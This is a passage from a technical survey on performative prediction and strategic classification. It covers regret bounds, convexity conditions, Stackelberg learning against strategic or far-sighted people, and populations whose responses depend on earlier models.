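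The resulting regret is about √T · max(d, √(dm)), where m is the number of coordinates in each data point. With d and m both 10, that is about 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 316,000 when the platform knows only the sensitivity. The loss can still depend on θ in any way. The analysis assumes the platform knows the base distribution, for example from data that predate the model. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that a finite sample from it would also work.

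### When the performative risk is convex

If the performative risk is convex, a platform that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum. But the performative risk can be non-convex even when the loss is strongly convex, as in the earlier example where the risk was −θ²/4.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* adds a condition called mixture dominance. For any two models θ and θ′, the data produced by a weighted average of the models must be no harder to predict, on average, than a mixture of the data produced by θ and θ′ with the same weights. This must hold whichever model makes the predictions. Location families satisfy the condition whenever the loss is convex in the data.

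The proof that this leads to convexity is short. Let h be the halfway model and let Δ be the distance between θ and θ′. By mixture dominance,

PR(h) ≤ ½ DPR(θ, h) + ½ DPR(θ′, h).

The loss has strong convexity μ, so on either set of data h has a loss at least μΔ²/8 below the average of the losses of θ and θ′. This gives

PR(h) ≤ ¼ [PR(θ) + PR(θ′) + DPR(θ, θ′) + DPR(θ′, θ)] − μΔ²/8.

The two decoupled risks evaluate each model on the other's data. Swapping the data back changes their sum by at most εβΔ², because the two data distributions are at most εΔ apart and the difference between the two models' losses changes by at most βΔ per unit of data. Therefore

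PR(h) ≤ ½ [PR(θ) + PR(θ′)] − (μ − 2εβ)Δ²/8.

The performative risk thus has curvature of at least μ − 2εβ = μ(1 − 2κ), so it is convex when the contraction ratio κ is at most 1/2. This threshold is half the limit for retraining. It cannot be raised in general, because there are examples with κ just above 1/2 in which retraining finds the worst model.

In some location families, the performative risk is convex no matter how strongly people react. For example, if z has mean εθ and variance 1, and the loss is (z − θ)²/2, the performative risk is (ε − 1)²θ²/2 plus a constant. Retraining multiplies θ by ε each round, so it diverges when ε is above 1, but moving downhill on the performative risk still finds the optimum at 0 easily.

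The platform cannot observe the slope of the performative risk directly. Zeroth-order methods estimate it by deploying randomly perturbed models and comparing their losses. They need about d²/τ² data points to get within τ of the optimum. For location families, *Outside the Echo Chamber* proposes a two-stage method that first estimates M from random deployments and then minimises the estimated risk on a computer. If the loss is smooth, the performative risk is strongly convex, and the data and the model have similar dimensions, this method needs about d/τ data points. For 10 parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, zeroth-order methods need about 1,000,000 data points and the two-stage method about 1,000, ignoring constants.

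The gap was similar in simulated credit scoring. The two-stage method converged after a few thousand data points, while the zeroth-order method had not fully converged after a million. When the reaction was far too strong for the guarantee to apply, the two-stage method lost a little accuracy, and the zeroth-order method did not reach a useful level of accuracy despite extensive tuning.

### Choosing the outcome first

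A performative risk that is not convex in the model may still be convex in the outcome the model produces. Suppose that deploying model θ makes viewers click with probability θ², each click earns 1, and promotion costs θ⁴. The performative risk is θ⁴ − θ², which is concave for θ below about 0.41. As a function of the click rate q = θ², the risk is q² − q, which is convex and lowest at q = 1/2.

In *Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) built an algorithm on this change of variables. The platform knows the type of distribution the data follow, but not how the deployed model determines the distribution's parameters, such as the click rate. An outer loop selects two nearby target distributions. For each one, an inner loop deploys a series of models until it finds one that approximately produces the target. The outer loop then compares the losses of the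 two models and moves its target in the direction of lower loss.

Chen and colleagues count regret per person rather than per round, since a poor model harms every person who encounters it. After N people, their bound is proportional to (d + k)N^(5/6), where k is the number of parameters of the data distribution. The bound also includes a factor for how hard it is to measure how far the data are from the target.

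The exponent 5/6 equals the elimination algorithm's exponent at a zooming dimension of 4, and it does not increase with the number of parameters. But the factor d + k can greatly delay the benefit. With 10 model parameters and one distribution parameter, 11·N^(5/6) falls below N^(11/12) only after about three trillion people.

The inner loop also relies on the strong assumption that the Kullback–Leibler divergence it minimises, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is convex in θ for every target. The click example satisfies this assumption, but a normal distribution with mean θ³ does not.

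### Fitting an approximate model of the response

The linear and two-stage methods assume that the platform has the right form for the response. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, asked what happens when it is wrong. In their procedure the platform deploys n randomly chosen models, fits a simple parametric model of the response to the resulting data, and then deploys the model that would be optimal if the fitted response were correct. They proved that

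excess risk ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all models, between the true performative risk and the risk under the best-fitting response with unlimited data. The statistical error comes from having only n observations, and for many problems it shrinks like 1/√n. The factor of 2 arises because the fitted response can underestimate the chosen model's risk and overestimate the true optimum's risk, each by up to the sum of the two errors.

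Lin and Zrnic illustrate this with a coin whose chance of heads is 0.5 + aθ + bθ² when the prediction is θ. Predictions lie between 0 and 1, and the loss is squared error. The platform leaves out the bθ² term and fits 0.5 + cθ. With unlimited data from uniformly random predictions, it finds c = a + 0.75b.

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, then c is 0.325 and the platform chooses θ = 0.964, while the true optimum is θ = 1. The platform's risk is 0.117 instead of 0.1, and more data from the same procedure will not close that gap. If the platform keeps using this model, its performative regret grows by 0.017 per round. The general bound allows an excess of 0.15, so it is very loose in this case.

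Even so, a wrong model of the response can be hard to improve on. Under the elimination algorithm, the excess risk of the final model shrinks like T^(−1/(d+2)) after T rounds with d parameters. Ignoring constants, reaching an excess risk of 0.017 takes about 200,000 rounds with one parameter and more than 10²¹ with ten.

If losses lie between 0 and 1 and a share p of the population does not follow the assumed response, this misspecification adds at most 4p to the excess risk. The bound is useful when p is 1%, where it equals 0.04, but weak when p is 20%, where it equals 0.8.

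In simulations, Lin and Zrnic added a quadratic term to a response that the platform assumed to be linear. The excess risk of their procedure fell quickly, then stopped falling at a value that depended on the size of the quadratic term. A zeroth-order method improved slowly, and retraining settled early on a poor model. A more flexible model of the response would reduce the misspecification error but take more data to fit.

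Without new deployments, some of this error is unavoidable. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) considers a learner who has only data from before deployment and knows only an interval for each parameter of the response. The unavoidable excess risk grows in proportion to the width of those intervals.

### Which rates can still improve

Performative feedback does not always help. Suppose the loss is z, whatever the model. Every model then has the same loss on the data from a given deployment, so those data provide no information about models the platform has not tried. This is an ordinary bandit problem, so lower bounds for bandits apply.

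Kleinberg and colleagues show that no algorithm can improve on the exponent (d+1)/(d+2) for every problem of dimension d, which settles the case in which the platform knows only the sensitivity. In the hard cases, the best arm lies in a small region that the player cannot distinguish from its surroundings without trying it. The elimination algorithm does better when reactions are weak or few models are nearly optimal, but it cannot have a better exponent in the worst case.

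For location families with one-dimensional data, setting the loss equal to the data point z gives a linear bandit, for which regret of order d√T is unavoidable. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove an upper bound that matches this up to logarithmic factors. When the data have more coordinates (m) than the model has parameters (d), their bound grows to √(dm)·√T, and they do not prove a matching lower bound.

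The best achievable regret is only partly known in the convex case. With d parameters and T rounds, the best lower bound was for a long time d√T, inherited from linear bandits, according to *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024). *The Price of Hidden Curvature* (2026) raises it for T above about d². The best known upper bound is the smaller of √d·T^(3/4) and d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithmic factors, and the new lower bound matches it for T between about d² and d^(10/3). With 100 parameters, this range runs from 10,000 to about 4.6 million rounds, so the best achievable regret over a million rounds is about 316,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10 parameters, a million rounds is well past the range, and the best achievable regret is between 10,000 and 31,600 on the same basis.

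Chen and colleagues also derive a regret bound of √(dN) for convex performative risk by deploying pairs of nearby models and comparing their losses. This is below the d√N regret that is unavoidable in noisy linear problems, so it can hold only when the noise in the two measurements largely cancels. Two deployments normally produce separate samples, whose noise does not cancel. The outer loop of their reparameterization algorithm relies on the same comparison, so its N^(5/6) rate is doubtful for the same reason.

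## What changes when people respond strategically?

The methods in the last section estimate the population's response from data, whatever its cause. In strategic classification the cause is known: people change their features to get a better decision. Their goals, and how hard it is for them to change their features, limit how the data can change, which can make learning easier. But when the decision jumps from rejection to acceptance, the best model can be very hard to find.

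### Paying to be accepted

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school considered book ownership in admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

"Strategic Classification" (Hardt et al., 2016) models strategic responses as a Stackelberg game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier f, which assigns each set of features 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A Contestant with features x can then change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and receives f(y) − c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a Contestant who would be rejected changes features only if some accepted features cost less than 2 to reach. The Jury wants its decisions to match the true labels of Contestants' original features.

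Suppose a book costs 0.04 and the school wants to admit families that own more than 100. If it requires 100 books, every family with at least 51 will get in, because 49 extra books cost 1.96. If it requires 150, only families that began with more than 100 will find it worthwhile to buy the rest. The school then makes no mistakes, but a qualified family with 101 books has to buy 49 more. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) introduced a measure of such costs, the social burden, and showed that more cautious rules benefit the institution but increase the burden on individuals.

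The same reasoning works for any separable cost, which has the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

Under such a cost function, a person is accepted exactly when c₁(x) is greater than the lowest c₂ of any accepted features, minus 2. Only that lowest value matters, so a threshold on c₂ does as well as any other classifier. With m labelled examples, the Jury needs to compare at most m + 1 thresholds. This search is efficient even when the true rule is computationally hard to learn, because people change their features in ways that remove the fine distinctions that make it hard.

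Hardt and colleagues tested the method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were substantially wrong.

### When the best classifier is hard to find

The method also works when the cost function is the minimum of k separable costs, and every cost function on a finite population has this form. But the method's running time grows like mᵏ, and k can be as large as the square of the population size.

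Hardt and colleagues proved that finding the best classifier for general costs is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No efficient method therefore exists unless P = NP. The problem remains NP-hard even if the Jury knows everyone's true label and the costs behave like distances. Finding the best achievable accuracy to within 1/Nᵃ is also NP-hard, for a population of N and any constant a above 0.

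A Jury might settle for a local optimum, a classifier that it cannot improve by changing its decision on any single set of features. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding one is PLS-hard. PLS is a class of local search problems in which each improvement is easy to find, but reaching a local optimum may take exponentially many. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in this class.

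Their proof starts from a network with weighted links. The task is to split the nodes into two groups so that moving any single node would not increase the total weight of the links between the groups. The proof turns each node into an unqualified person and each link into a qualified person, who can imitate the person at either end. For each qualified person, it also adds a more common unqualified person who can imitate them, so accepting the qualified person's own features would do more harm than good.

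The Jury can therefore admit the qualified people only by accepting the features of some nodes. This reproduces the original task if the qualified person on a link of weight w has weight 2w and each node's person has the total weight of the links at that node. A link then contributes 2w − w = w to the Jury's payoff if the Jury accepts exactly one end, 2w − 2w = 0 if it accepts both, and 0 if it accepts neither, so the payoff increases with the total weight of the links between accepted and rejected nodes.

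These results concern performative optimality. How hard it is to find a performatively stable classifier in the standard game is still an open question. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding one is PPAD-hard if the Jury can also set the costs of moving, for example through audits and penalties, and must choose from a given list of classifiers.

### How far people move for a higher score

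Hardt and colleagues assume that people care only about being accepted. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, assume instead that they want as high a score as possible. A linear model θ gives reported features x̂ the score θ · x̂. If the cost of moving is quadratic, a person with true features x chooses x̂ to maximise

θ · x̂ − ½(x̂ − x)ᵀΛ(x̂ − x),

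where the positive definite matrix Λ describes how costly each feature is to change. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so θ = Λ(x̂ − x), which gives

x̂ = x + Λ⁻¹θ.

For example, let a credit score put weights of 2 and 1 on two features, and let Λ be diagonal with entries 4 and 0.5. Applicants then raise the first feature by 2/4 = 0.5 and the second by 1/0.5 = 2. The second feature moves four times as far, despite having half the weight, because it is much easier to change. The score rises by 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 3, for an effort of 1.5. Doubling both weights would double the moves and quadruple the score inflation to 12.

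If all applicants have the same costs, the response is a location family with M = Λ⁻¹. The sensitivity ε is the largest eigenvalue of Λ⁻¹, which is 2 here. Every applicant's score rises by the same 3 points, so a bank that knows Λ can raise its cutoff by 3 and make the same decisions as before.

*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) argues that assuming that responses are known removes much of the problem. It proves that a classifier optimised for one assumed cost can be much less accurate if the true cost differs. In the example, if changing features costs half as much as the bank believes, applicants raise their scores by 6 points instead of 3, so those up to 3 points below the intended cutoff get loans.

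### Learning from manipulated features

Dong and colleagues study a learner who knows neither people's true features nor their costs of changing them, both of which can differ from person to person. An adversary chooses in advance which person arrives in each round. The learner deploys a linear classifier, the person responds to it, and the learner then sees the reported features and the true label. Only people with a negative label, such as spammers, manipulate their features.

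The learner aims for low Stackelberg regret, which is policy regret when people respond immediately and only to the current classifier. If these people are drawn from a fixed distribution, Stackelberg regret also equals performative regret in expectation.

The loss may not be convex in θ once people respond to θ. With quadratic costs, a spammer's score is

θ · x̂ = θ · x + θᵀΛ⁻¹θ,

which is convex in θ. The logistic loss on a spammer is an increasing convex function of this score, so it is convex too. For an honest sender, x̂ = x and the usual logistic loss is convex as well.

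The loss may not be convex if honest senders also respond. For example, if a sender with a positive label and x = 0 manipulated a single feature with Λ = 1, the loss would be log(1 + exp(−θ²)), which is not convex because it has a peak at θ = 0.

The result extends to any cost f(x̂ − x) that is convex, positive for every nonzero move, and homogeneous of some degree r above 1, so doubling a move multiplies its cost by 2ʳ. The best response is then x plus a subgradient of f*, the convex conjugate of f, at θ. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions gives a score of θ · x + s·f*(θ), where 1/r + 1/s = 1, and this is convex because f* is. The degree must be above 1 because, when cost is proportional to distance, a person who gains from the first step gains just as much from every later one and so has no finite best response.

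On honest rounds, the learner can calculate the gradient of its loss. On rounds with a spammer, it sees only the loss of the deployed classifier, because it does not know how the spammer would have responded to a slightly different one. On those rounds Dong and colleagues therefore use a zeroth-order method. If a share p of n people are strategic, the regret with d features is, ignoring constants, at most

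√n + p^(1/4) · √d · n^(3/4).

With 10 features and a million people, the first term of the bound is 1,000. The second term is 100,000 if everyone responds strategically and 10,000 if only one person in 10,000 does, so even rare manipulation can account for most of the regret in this bound.

### A conflict between two kinds of regret

In the promotion example, low external regret led the platform away from its optimum. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019) proved in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* that the same conflict can arise in classification. In their model, each person can report any features within distance δ of the true ones, and the learner's loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one.

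Their example has two classifiers. Classifier h accepts people with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, and h′ accepts people with x₂ ≤ 0.5x₁ + 0.25. People can move up to 0.1 and start from one of four points:

| True features | Qualified? | Share | Response to h | Response to h′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5) | No | 5% | Moves and is accepted | Moves and is accepted |
| (0.6, 0.6) | No | 15% | Stays and is accepted | Moves and is accepted |
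| (0.8, 0.9) | Yes | 5% | Stays and is accepted | Cannot reach the line and is rejected |
| (0.65, 0.3) | Yes | 75% | Moves and is accepted | Stays and is accepted |

When deployed, h is wrong about the first two groups and has a loss of 0.20. Classifier h′ is wrong about the first three and has a loss of 0.25, so h is the better choice.

The reported data suggest the opposite. On the features that people report to h, h′ would reject both unqualified groups and be wrong only about the third group, for a loss of 0.05. On the features reported to h′, h would wrongly reject the largest group, whose members had no reason to change their features, and wrongly accept the second group, for a loss of 0.90.

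Now suppose the learner deploys h in a share q of rounds and h′ in the rest. Its expected loss per round is 0.25 − 0.05q. In hindsight, h′ always looks like the better fixed choice on the reported data, with a loss of 0.25 − 0.2q. Per round, therefore,

external regret = 0.15q, and Stackelberg regret = 0.05(1 − q).

No sequence of choices can bring both to zero. A learner with vanishing external regret must deploy h′ almost always, and its loss is then 0.05 higher per round than it would be with h.

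Low external regret and low Stackelberg regret do not conflict in every game. If people's best response to a classifier is always the worst one for the learner, Stackelberg regret is at most external regret, so standard online algorithms are enough to keep both low. The inequality is reversed when people's best response is always the best one for the learner, and low external regret then no longer guarantees low Stackelberg regret.

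Chen, Liu and Podimata developed an algorithm called Grinder to bound Stackelberg regret in general. It relies on a person's true features lying within δ of the reported ones, which means that any other report by that person would lie within 2δ of the observed one. If a classifier's boundary is more than 2δ from the observed report, its decision would have been the same whatever the person reported. The learner can therefore calculate that classifier's loss without deploying it.

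Each report thus divides the space of classifiers into regions, and within some of these the loss is known. Let V be the volume of the whole space divided by that of the smallest region after T rounds. Grinder's regret is at most about

√(T · log(TV) · log V),

and no algorithm can guarantee less than about √(T · log V). With T and V both a million, these are about 19,500 and 3,700, ignoring constants. V depends on who arrives, however, and the bound is useful only if log V is much smaller than √T.

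Grinder is also slow, because it has to calculate the volumes of the regions, which is computationally hard. Even with a fast routine for this, its running time grows like Tᵈ. In simulations of 1,000 rounds, it outperformed EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, though its performance worsened as δ increased.

A leader can do much better if it sees information that helps predict the follower's behaviour. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025) assumes that an unknown rule from a given class links this information to the follower's type. It defines a dimension for the game and the class together, and gives an algorithm whose total regret never exceeds that dimension, because whenever the algorithm incurs regret, the dimension of the rules that remain possible falls by at least as much.

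This dimension is never larger than the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best predictor of the follower's type. It can be smaller because confusing two types is harmless when the leader's best action is the same against both.

### Who leads when both sides adapt

The results so far assume that people respond fully before the learner's next move. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) let both sides adapt over time and showed that the slower one becomes the leader. Spammers can adapt fully to a spam filter that stays in place for months. But if the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers do best by anticipating how the filter will react. Ride-sharing drivers have similarly logged off together to trigger surge pricing, then returned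 once fares had risen.

A platform can therefore choose its role by choosing how often it updates. For a slow platform with d parameters and convex performative risk, Zrnic and colleagues prove a regret bound of about √d · T^(3/4) over T deployments, plus a term for how far people are from their best responses. A fixed number of updates by people per deployment is enough to keep that term from changing the rate, provided they improve their behaviour by gradient descent on a suitably curved objective and continue from where they left off. If they started over after each deployment, the term could grow linearly with T.

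Leading is not always an advantage. In one of their examples, a platform uses linear regression to predict an outcome from a feature that people can inflate. With one feature of variance 1 and a true coefficient of 1, the platform's loss is, apart from unavoidable noise,

½[(1 − θ)² + m²θ²],

where m is the amount by which people raise the feature. They can raise it by up to 2, and they want a high prediction, so their gain is mθ.

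If the platform leads with any positive θ, people choose m = 2. The platform's best θ is then 0.2, which gives it a loss of 0.40 and gives people a gain of 0.4. If people lead, they know that the platform will respond with θ = 1/(1 + m²), giving the feature less weight the more they inflate it. Their gain is m/(1 + m²), which is highest at m = 1. The platform then sets θ to 0.5, its loss is 0.25, and people gain 0.5, so both sides do better than when the platform leads.

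This only happens if people act as a group. When θ is 0.5, a single person who raises the feature by 2 instead of 1 gains 1 instead of 0.5 and has almost no effect on the next model. If everyone does this, m returns to 2 and the advantage disappears. The drivers could trigger surge pricing because they coordinated, but loan applicants who have never met would find it harder to show restraint.

### People who look ahead

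Someone who deals with the same learner repeatedly may accept a worse result now in order to mislead it. A spammer, for example, could leave a weakness in the filter unused for a while so that the filter does not learn to close it. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) shows how a learner can remove most of this incentive by reacting more slowly.

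They assume that a payoff k rounds from now is worth γᵏ times as much as the same payoff today, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. For example, a person might have a probability of 1 − γ of leaving after each round. Suppose the learner waits D rounds before using any observation, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Misleading it today can then bring a total benefit of at most

γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + γᴰ⁺² + … = γᴰ/(1 − γ).

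If the learner waits D rounds before reacting to a response, a person who maximises payoff with discount factor γ will give up at most γᴰ/(1 − γ) today to influence it, so every response is within that amount of the best one. Reducing this bound to 0.01 requires a delay of 66 rounds when γ is 0.9 and 917 when γ is 0.99.

One way to create the delay is to run D copies of a learning algorithm in rotation, so that each copy acts only once every D rounds. In strategic classification with d features, a single copy has regret of about √d · T^(3/4) over T rounds. Each of the D copies plays T/D rounds, so together their regret is about

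D · √d · (T/D)^(3/4) = D^(1/4) · √d · T^(3/4).

A delay of 917 rounds therefore makes the bound only about 5.5 times larger. The delay must also be long enough that the remaining errors in people's responses do not dominate the regret, but halving those errors takes only a fixed number of extra rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, this calculation matches the bound Haghtalab and colleagues state for strategic classification, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of D.

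Small errors in people's responses can do more damage in other games. When a defender divides guards among n targets, an attacker who is almost indifferent between two of them may lose little by switching, but the switch can sharply change the defender's payoff. Haghtalab and colleagues designed an algorithm that tolerates such switches. Its regret is at most about n(log T + 1/(1 − γ)), so the attacker's looking ahead adds an amount to the regret that does not grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors.

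For strategic classification, setting the delay requires knowing γ. For security games and pricing, Haghtalab and colleagues also have methods that work without knowing γ. These methods run several copies of the algorithm, each with a different guess for the delay, and combine what the copies learn. This multiplies the regret bound by about 1/(1 − γ).

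## What if the population remembers earlier models?

Most of the bounds so far assume that people react only to the current model. But viewers who left a platform because of heavy promotion may stay away after it cuts promotion, and drivers may take months to get used to a new parking price. Today's data then depend partly on earlier models.

External regret leaves out such lasting damage, because it judges every alternative on the data that occurred. Policy regret counts it.

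### When one mistake is permanent

Some lasting effects make low policy regret impossible. In the proof by Arora and colleagues, the adversary picks one first action that causes a loss of 1 in every later round. The learner must choose at least one of its k possible first actions with probability 1/k or more, and the adversary can pick that one. Expected policy regret over T rounds is then at least about T/k. For example, if a platform has to guess which of two home pages would drive all visitors away for good, its expected policy regret over 1,000 rounds is about 500.

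The damage can also build up gradually. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary for EXP3, the bandit algorithm that sets the probability of each action from past losses. In each round the adversary calculates these probabilities and makes each action's loss equal to its probability. The probabilities become equal, so EXP3 loses about 1/k per round. Against the same adversary, the total loss of a player who always chose one action would grow more slowly than T.

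Farina and Perdomo's stability result for populations with memory holds even for these adversaries, so a sequence of models can be stable while its policy regret grows linearly. To guarantee low policy regret, one has to assume that the effects of old models end or fade.

### A population with a state

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced the distribution map with a transition map, which takes the current data distribution and the deployed model and gives the next distribution. The current distribution is the population's state and reflects all the effects of earlier models. If the transition map always brings different states closer together, then repeatedly deploying one model leads to a distribution that depends only on that model. Brown and colleagues call the model's loss on this distribution its long-run loss, and define the optimal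 model as the one with the lowest long-run loss.

In the simplest case, people adjust gradually. In each round a share s of the distribution changes to what the current model would bring about, and the rest carries over:

next distribution = (1 − s) × current distribution + s × D(θ).

When the update speed s is 1, the population has no memory. When s is 0.1, a change of model takes 44 rounds to have 99% of its effect, and when s is 0.01, it takes 459 rounds.

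*Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) estimated s from a pilot scheme in San Francisco that adjusted parking prices to demand. On one block near Fisherman's Wharf, s was about 0.041 per week. In the paper's model, raising the price by $1 eventually lowers occupancy there by about 16 percentage points. But the city changed its prices about every eight weeks, and by then only 28% of that drop, or 4.5 points, would have happened. A planner who mistook this for the full effect would underestimate the response by a factor of 3.5, and might raise the price much too far.

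Memory can also prevent retraining from converging. Brown and colleagues proved that retraining converges if ε(1 + β/μ) is below 1, where ε now bounds how strongly the next distribution depends on both the model and the current distribution. In their example, the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the current outcome, and retraining sets θ equal to d. Each round multiplies the change in the model by 2ε, so retraining diverges when ε is above 1/2. Without memory, retraining with the same loss would converge whenever ε is below 1.

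For gradual adjustment, this condition is much too strict. It fails whenever s is below 1/2, because the next distribution then depends too strongly on the current one. Yet retraining converges for every s above 0 if the contraction ratio κ is below 1. When two runs of retraining start from different distributions, a share 1 − s of the distance between them carries over in each round, and the updated share adds at most sκ times the distance. Each round therefore multiplies the distance by at most 1 − s(1 − κ). In the promotion example with s = 0.1, this factor is 0.925, so reducing the distance to a thousandth takes 89 rounds instead of 5. The platform still ends up at the stable level of 4/3, not at the optimum.

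### Splitting policy regret in two

Brown and colleagues did not bound regret, which they said lacks a clear interpretation when the population can adapt. Policy regret does have one, and Kumar, Dean and Kleinberg (2022), in *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory*, showed how to bound it when losses depend on the entire history of choices. In their framework the history follows a linear rule,

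hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ,

where B adds the current choice xₜ to the history and A determines how older choices fade. The loss in round t is fₜ(hₜ). The player knows A and B, and learns fₜ after the round. An adversary picks the loss functions in advance. They are convex and change by at most L per unit of change in the history.

Let gₜ(x) be the loss that round t would have had if the player had chosen x in every round up to then. Policy regret is the sum of two terms:

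- memory term: Σₜ [fₜ(hₜ) − gₜ(xₜ)]
- OCO term: Σₜ gₜ(xₜ) − min over x of Σₜ gₜ(x).

The memory term is the extra loss that arises because the actual history differs from the one the current choice would have produced. The OCO term is ordinary external regret, because gₜ depends on a single choice. Since the player knows the dynamics, it can compute gₜ and run follow-the-regularized-leader on it.

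That algorithm also keeps the memory term small, because it moves slowly. Let G be the most that gₜ can change per unit of change in x, and let the regularizer have strong convexity 1. With step size η, consecutive choices are at most ηG apart, so the choice made k rounds ago is within kηG of the current one. The norm ‖Aᵏ‖ limits how much influence a choice still has after k rounds. The actual history therefore differs from the hypothetical one by at most ηGH, where

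H = Σₖ k‖Aᵏ‖.

Kumar and colleagues call H the effective memory capacity. It adds up the remaining influence of all past choices, weighted by their age. If the regularizer also has a range of 1, then

policy regret ≤ ηTLGH + ηTG² + 1/η,

and the best step size gives a bound of 2√(TG(G + LH)). Without memory, H is 0 and this is an ordinary OCO bound. The longer the memory, the smaller the steps should be.

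Kumar and colleagues also applied this analysis to the control of physical systems with linear dynamics and removed the log T factors from an earlier bound.

### How regret depends on the speed of adjustment

Kumar and colleagues derived a policy regret bound that grows like √T · s^(−1/2) for a population that adjusts gradually. They assume that the platform knows s and the distribution map, and that the map is a location family, so the data shift linearly with the model. The losses must be convex but can change from round to round.

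The dependence on s arises because people respond to older models when s is smaller. In any round, a share s(1 − s)^(k−1) of the distribution reflects the model from k rounds ago, so the average age is 1/s rounds. Suppose the promotion platform changes its level by at most 0.01 per round. When s is 0.1, current interest reflects levels that are on average at most 0.1 away from the current one, so interest is within 0.025 of what it would be if the current level had always applied. With promotion between 0 and 3, this lag increases the loss by at most 0.075 per round. When s is 0.01, the limit is ten times as high unless the platform changes its level more slowly.

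Up to constants, the lag adds ηT/s to the regret over the whole run, and the regularizer adds 1/η. The two terms are equal when η = √(s/T), which gives a regret of √(T/s). The loss from holding one promotion level throughout is convex in that level, which is enough for the proof even though the promotion loss is not convex in promotion and interest together.

Lowering s from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the factor s^(−1/2) from about 3.2 to 10, so the platform needs ten times as many rounds to reach the same average regret. At the speed Ray and colleagues estimated for parking, reducing average regret to 0.1 would take about 2,400 weeks, or 47 years, ignoring constants. The bound therefore guarantees little over a realistic period when people adjust this slowly.

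The constant in the published bound needs a correction because the proof omits the current model's direct effect on its own loss. The published constant is proportional to the strength of the population's response, so it would be zero if people did not react at all, even though ordinary OCO regret would remain. Including the direct effect changes the constant but not the bound's dependence on T and s.

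### Why it helps to hold a model for longer

Kumar and colleagues also analysed a version of the algorithm that keeps each choice for a batch of rounds. When the population adjusts gradually, batches of about 1/s rounds leave the order of the regret bound unchanged. With s = 0.01, a platform would change its model about 10,000 times in a million rounds instead of up to a million times. Changing the model more often gains little because most of a model's effect comes later.

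When the platform does not know the dynamics, batches also make the data easier to interpret, since later rounds of a batch mostly reflect the current model. Arora and colleagues used batches to turn any bandit algorithm with low external regret into one with low policy regret, provided that losses depend only on the current choice and the previous m choices. Their method repeats each choice for τ rounds and gives the bandit algorithm the average loss as a single observation.

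The first m rounds of a batch still reflect older choices, which costs at most m per batch, or mT/τ in total. The bandit algorithm now makes only T/τ decisions, but each one counts τ times. If its external regret after J decisions is √J, the total is about

√(τT) + mT/τ.

With batches of about T^(1/3) rounds, regret grows like T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, batches of 100 rounds give a regret of about 20,000 over a million rounds with m = 1, compared with 1,000 for the original algorithm when the population has no memory. The method does not require knowing m.

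A population that adjusts gradually never completely forgets earlier decisions, but Ray and colleagues showed that holding each decision until its effect is nearly complete is enough. When the performative risk is strongly convex, their methods find the optimum at the same rate as standard methods do when the population has no memory, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on s. In simulations based on the parking data, however, the zeroth-order method, which uses only losses, converged faster with shorter batches. It tries prices in random directions and needs many trials to average out the noise, and shorter batches allow more trials in the same time.

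Waiting longer to retrain does not necessarily make outcomes fairer either. Brown and colleagues simulated credit scoring with three groups of applicants. One group reacted to each new model immediately, another reacted one round late, and the third reacted two rounds late. When the bank retrained every round, the best-informed group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the worst-informed group over the first ten rounds. When the bank waited three rounds for everyone to catch up, the difference was still 2.09%.

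### Choices that cannot be overwritten

Kumar and colleagues proved that the memory dependence in their general bound is unavoidable in the worst case. Their construction relies on a player being unable to change its past choices after learning that they were bad.

Suppose the loss can depend on the last m choices, each between −1 and 1. The adversary divides time into blocks of m rounds and tosses a coin for each block to choose a sign, +1 or −1. The loss in each round is this sign times a sum of remembered choices, divided by √m. The sum leaves out every choice made after the first round of the block. When m is 3, the second block has these losses:

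| Round | Loss, apart from the sign and the factor 1/√3 |
|---|---|
| 4 | x₂ + x₃ + x₄ |
| 5 | x₃ + x₄ |
| 6 | x₄ |

The player learns the sign after round 4, but by then it has made every choice that affects the block. Its expected loss is therefore zero whatever it does.

A player who always chose x would have a loss of ±6x/√3 in this block. For general m, the loss is about ±m^(3/2)x/2. Over T/m blocks the signs typically add up to about ±√(T/m), and the best fixed choice in hindsight is the endpoint that makes the total loss negative, for a gain of about m√T/2. Every algorithm therefore has policy regret of order m√T, which matches the upper bound that Kumar and colleagues prove for this case. If the adversary tossed a new coin every round, the same argument would give only √(mT).

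A similar construction for histories that fade by a factor of 1 − s per round gives a lower bound of order √T/s. This is higher than the √(T/s) upper bound for performative prediction because a longer memory in the construction also increases the total effect of past choices on the loss. In performative prediction, by contrast, the shares of the population responding to different models always add up to 1.

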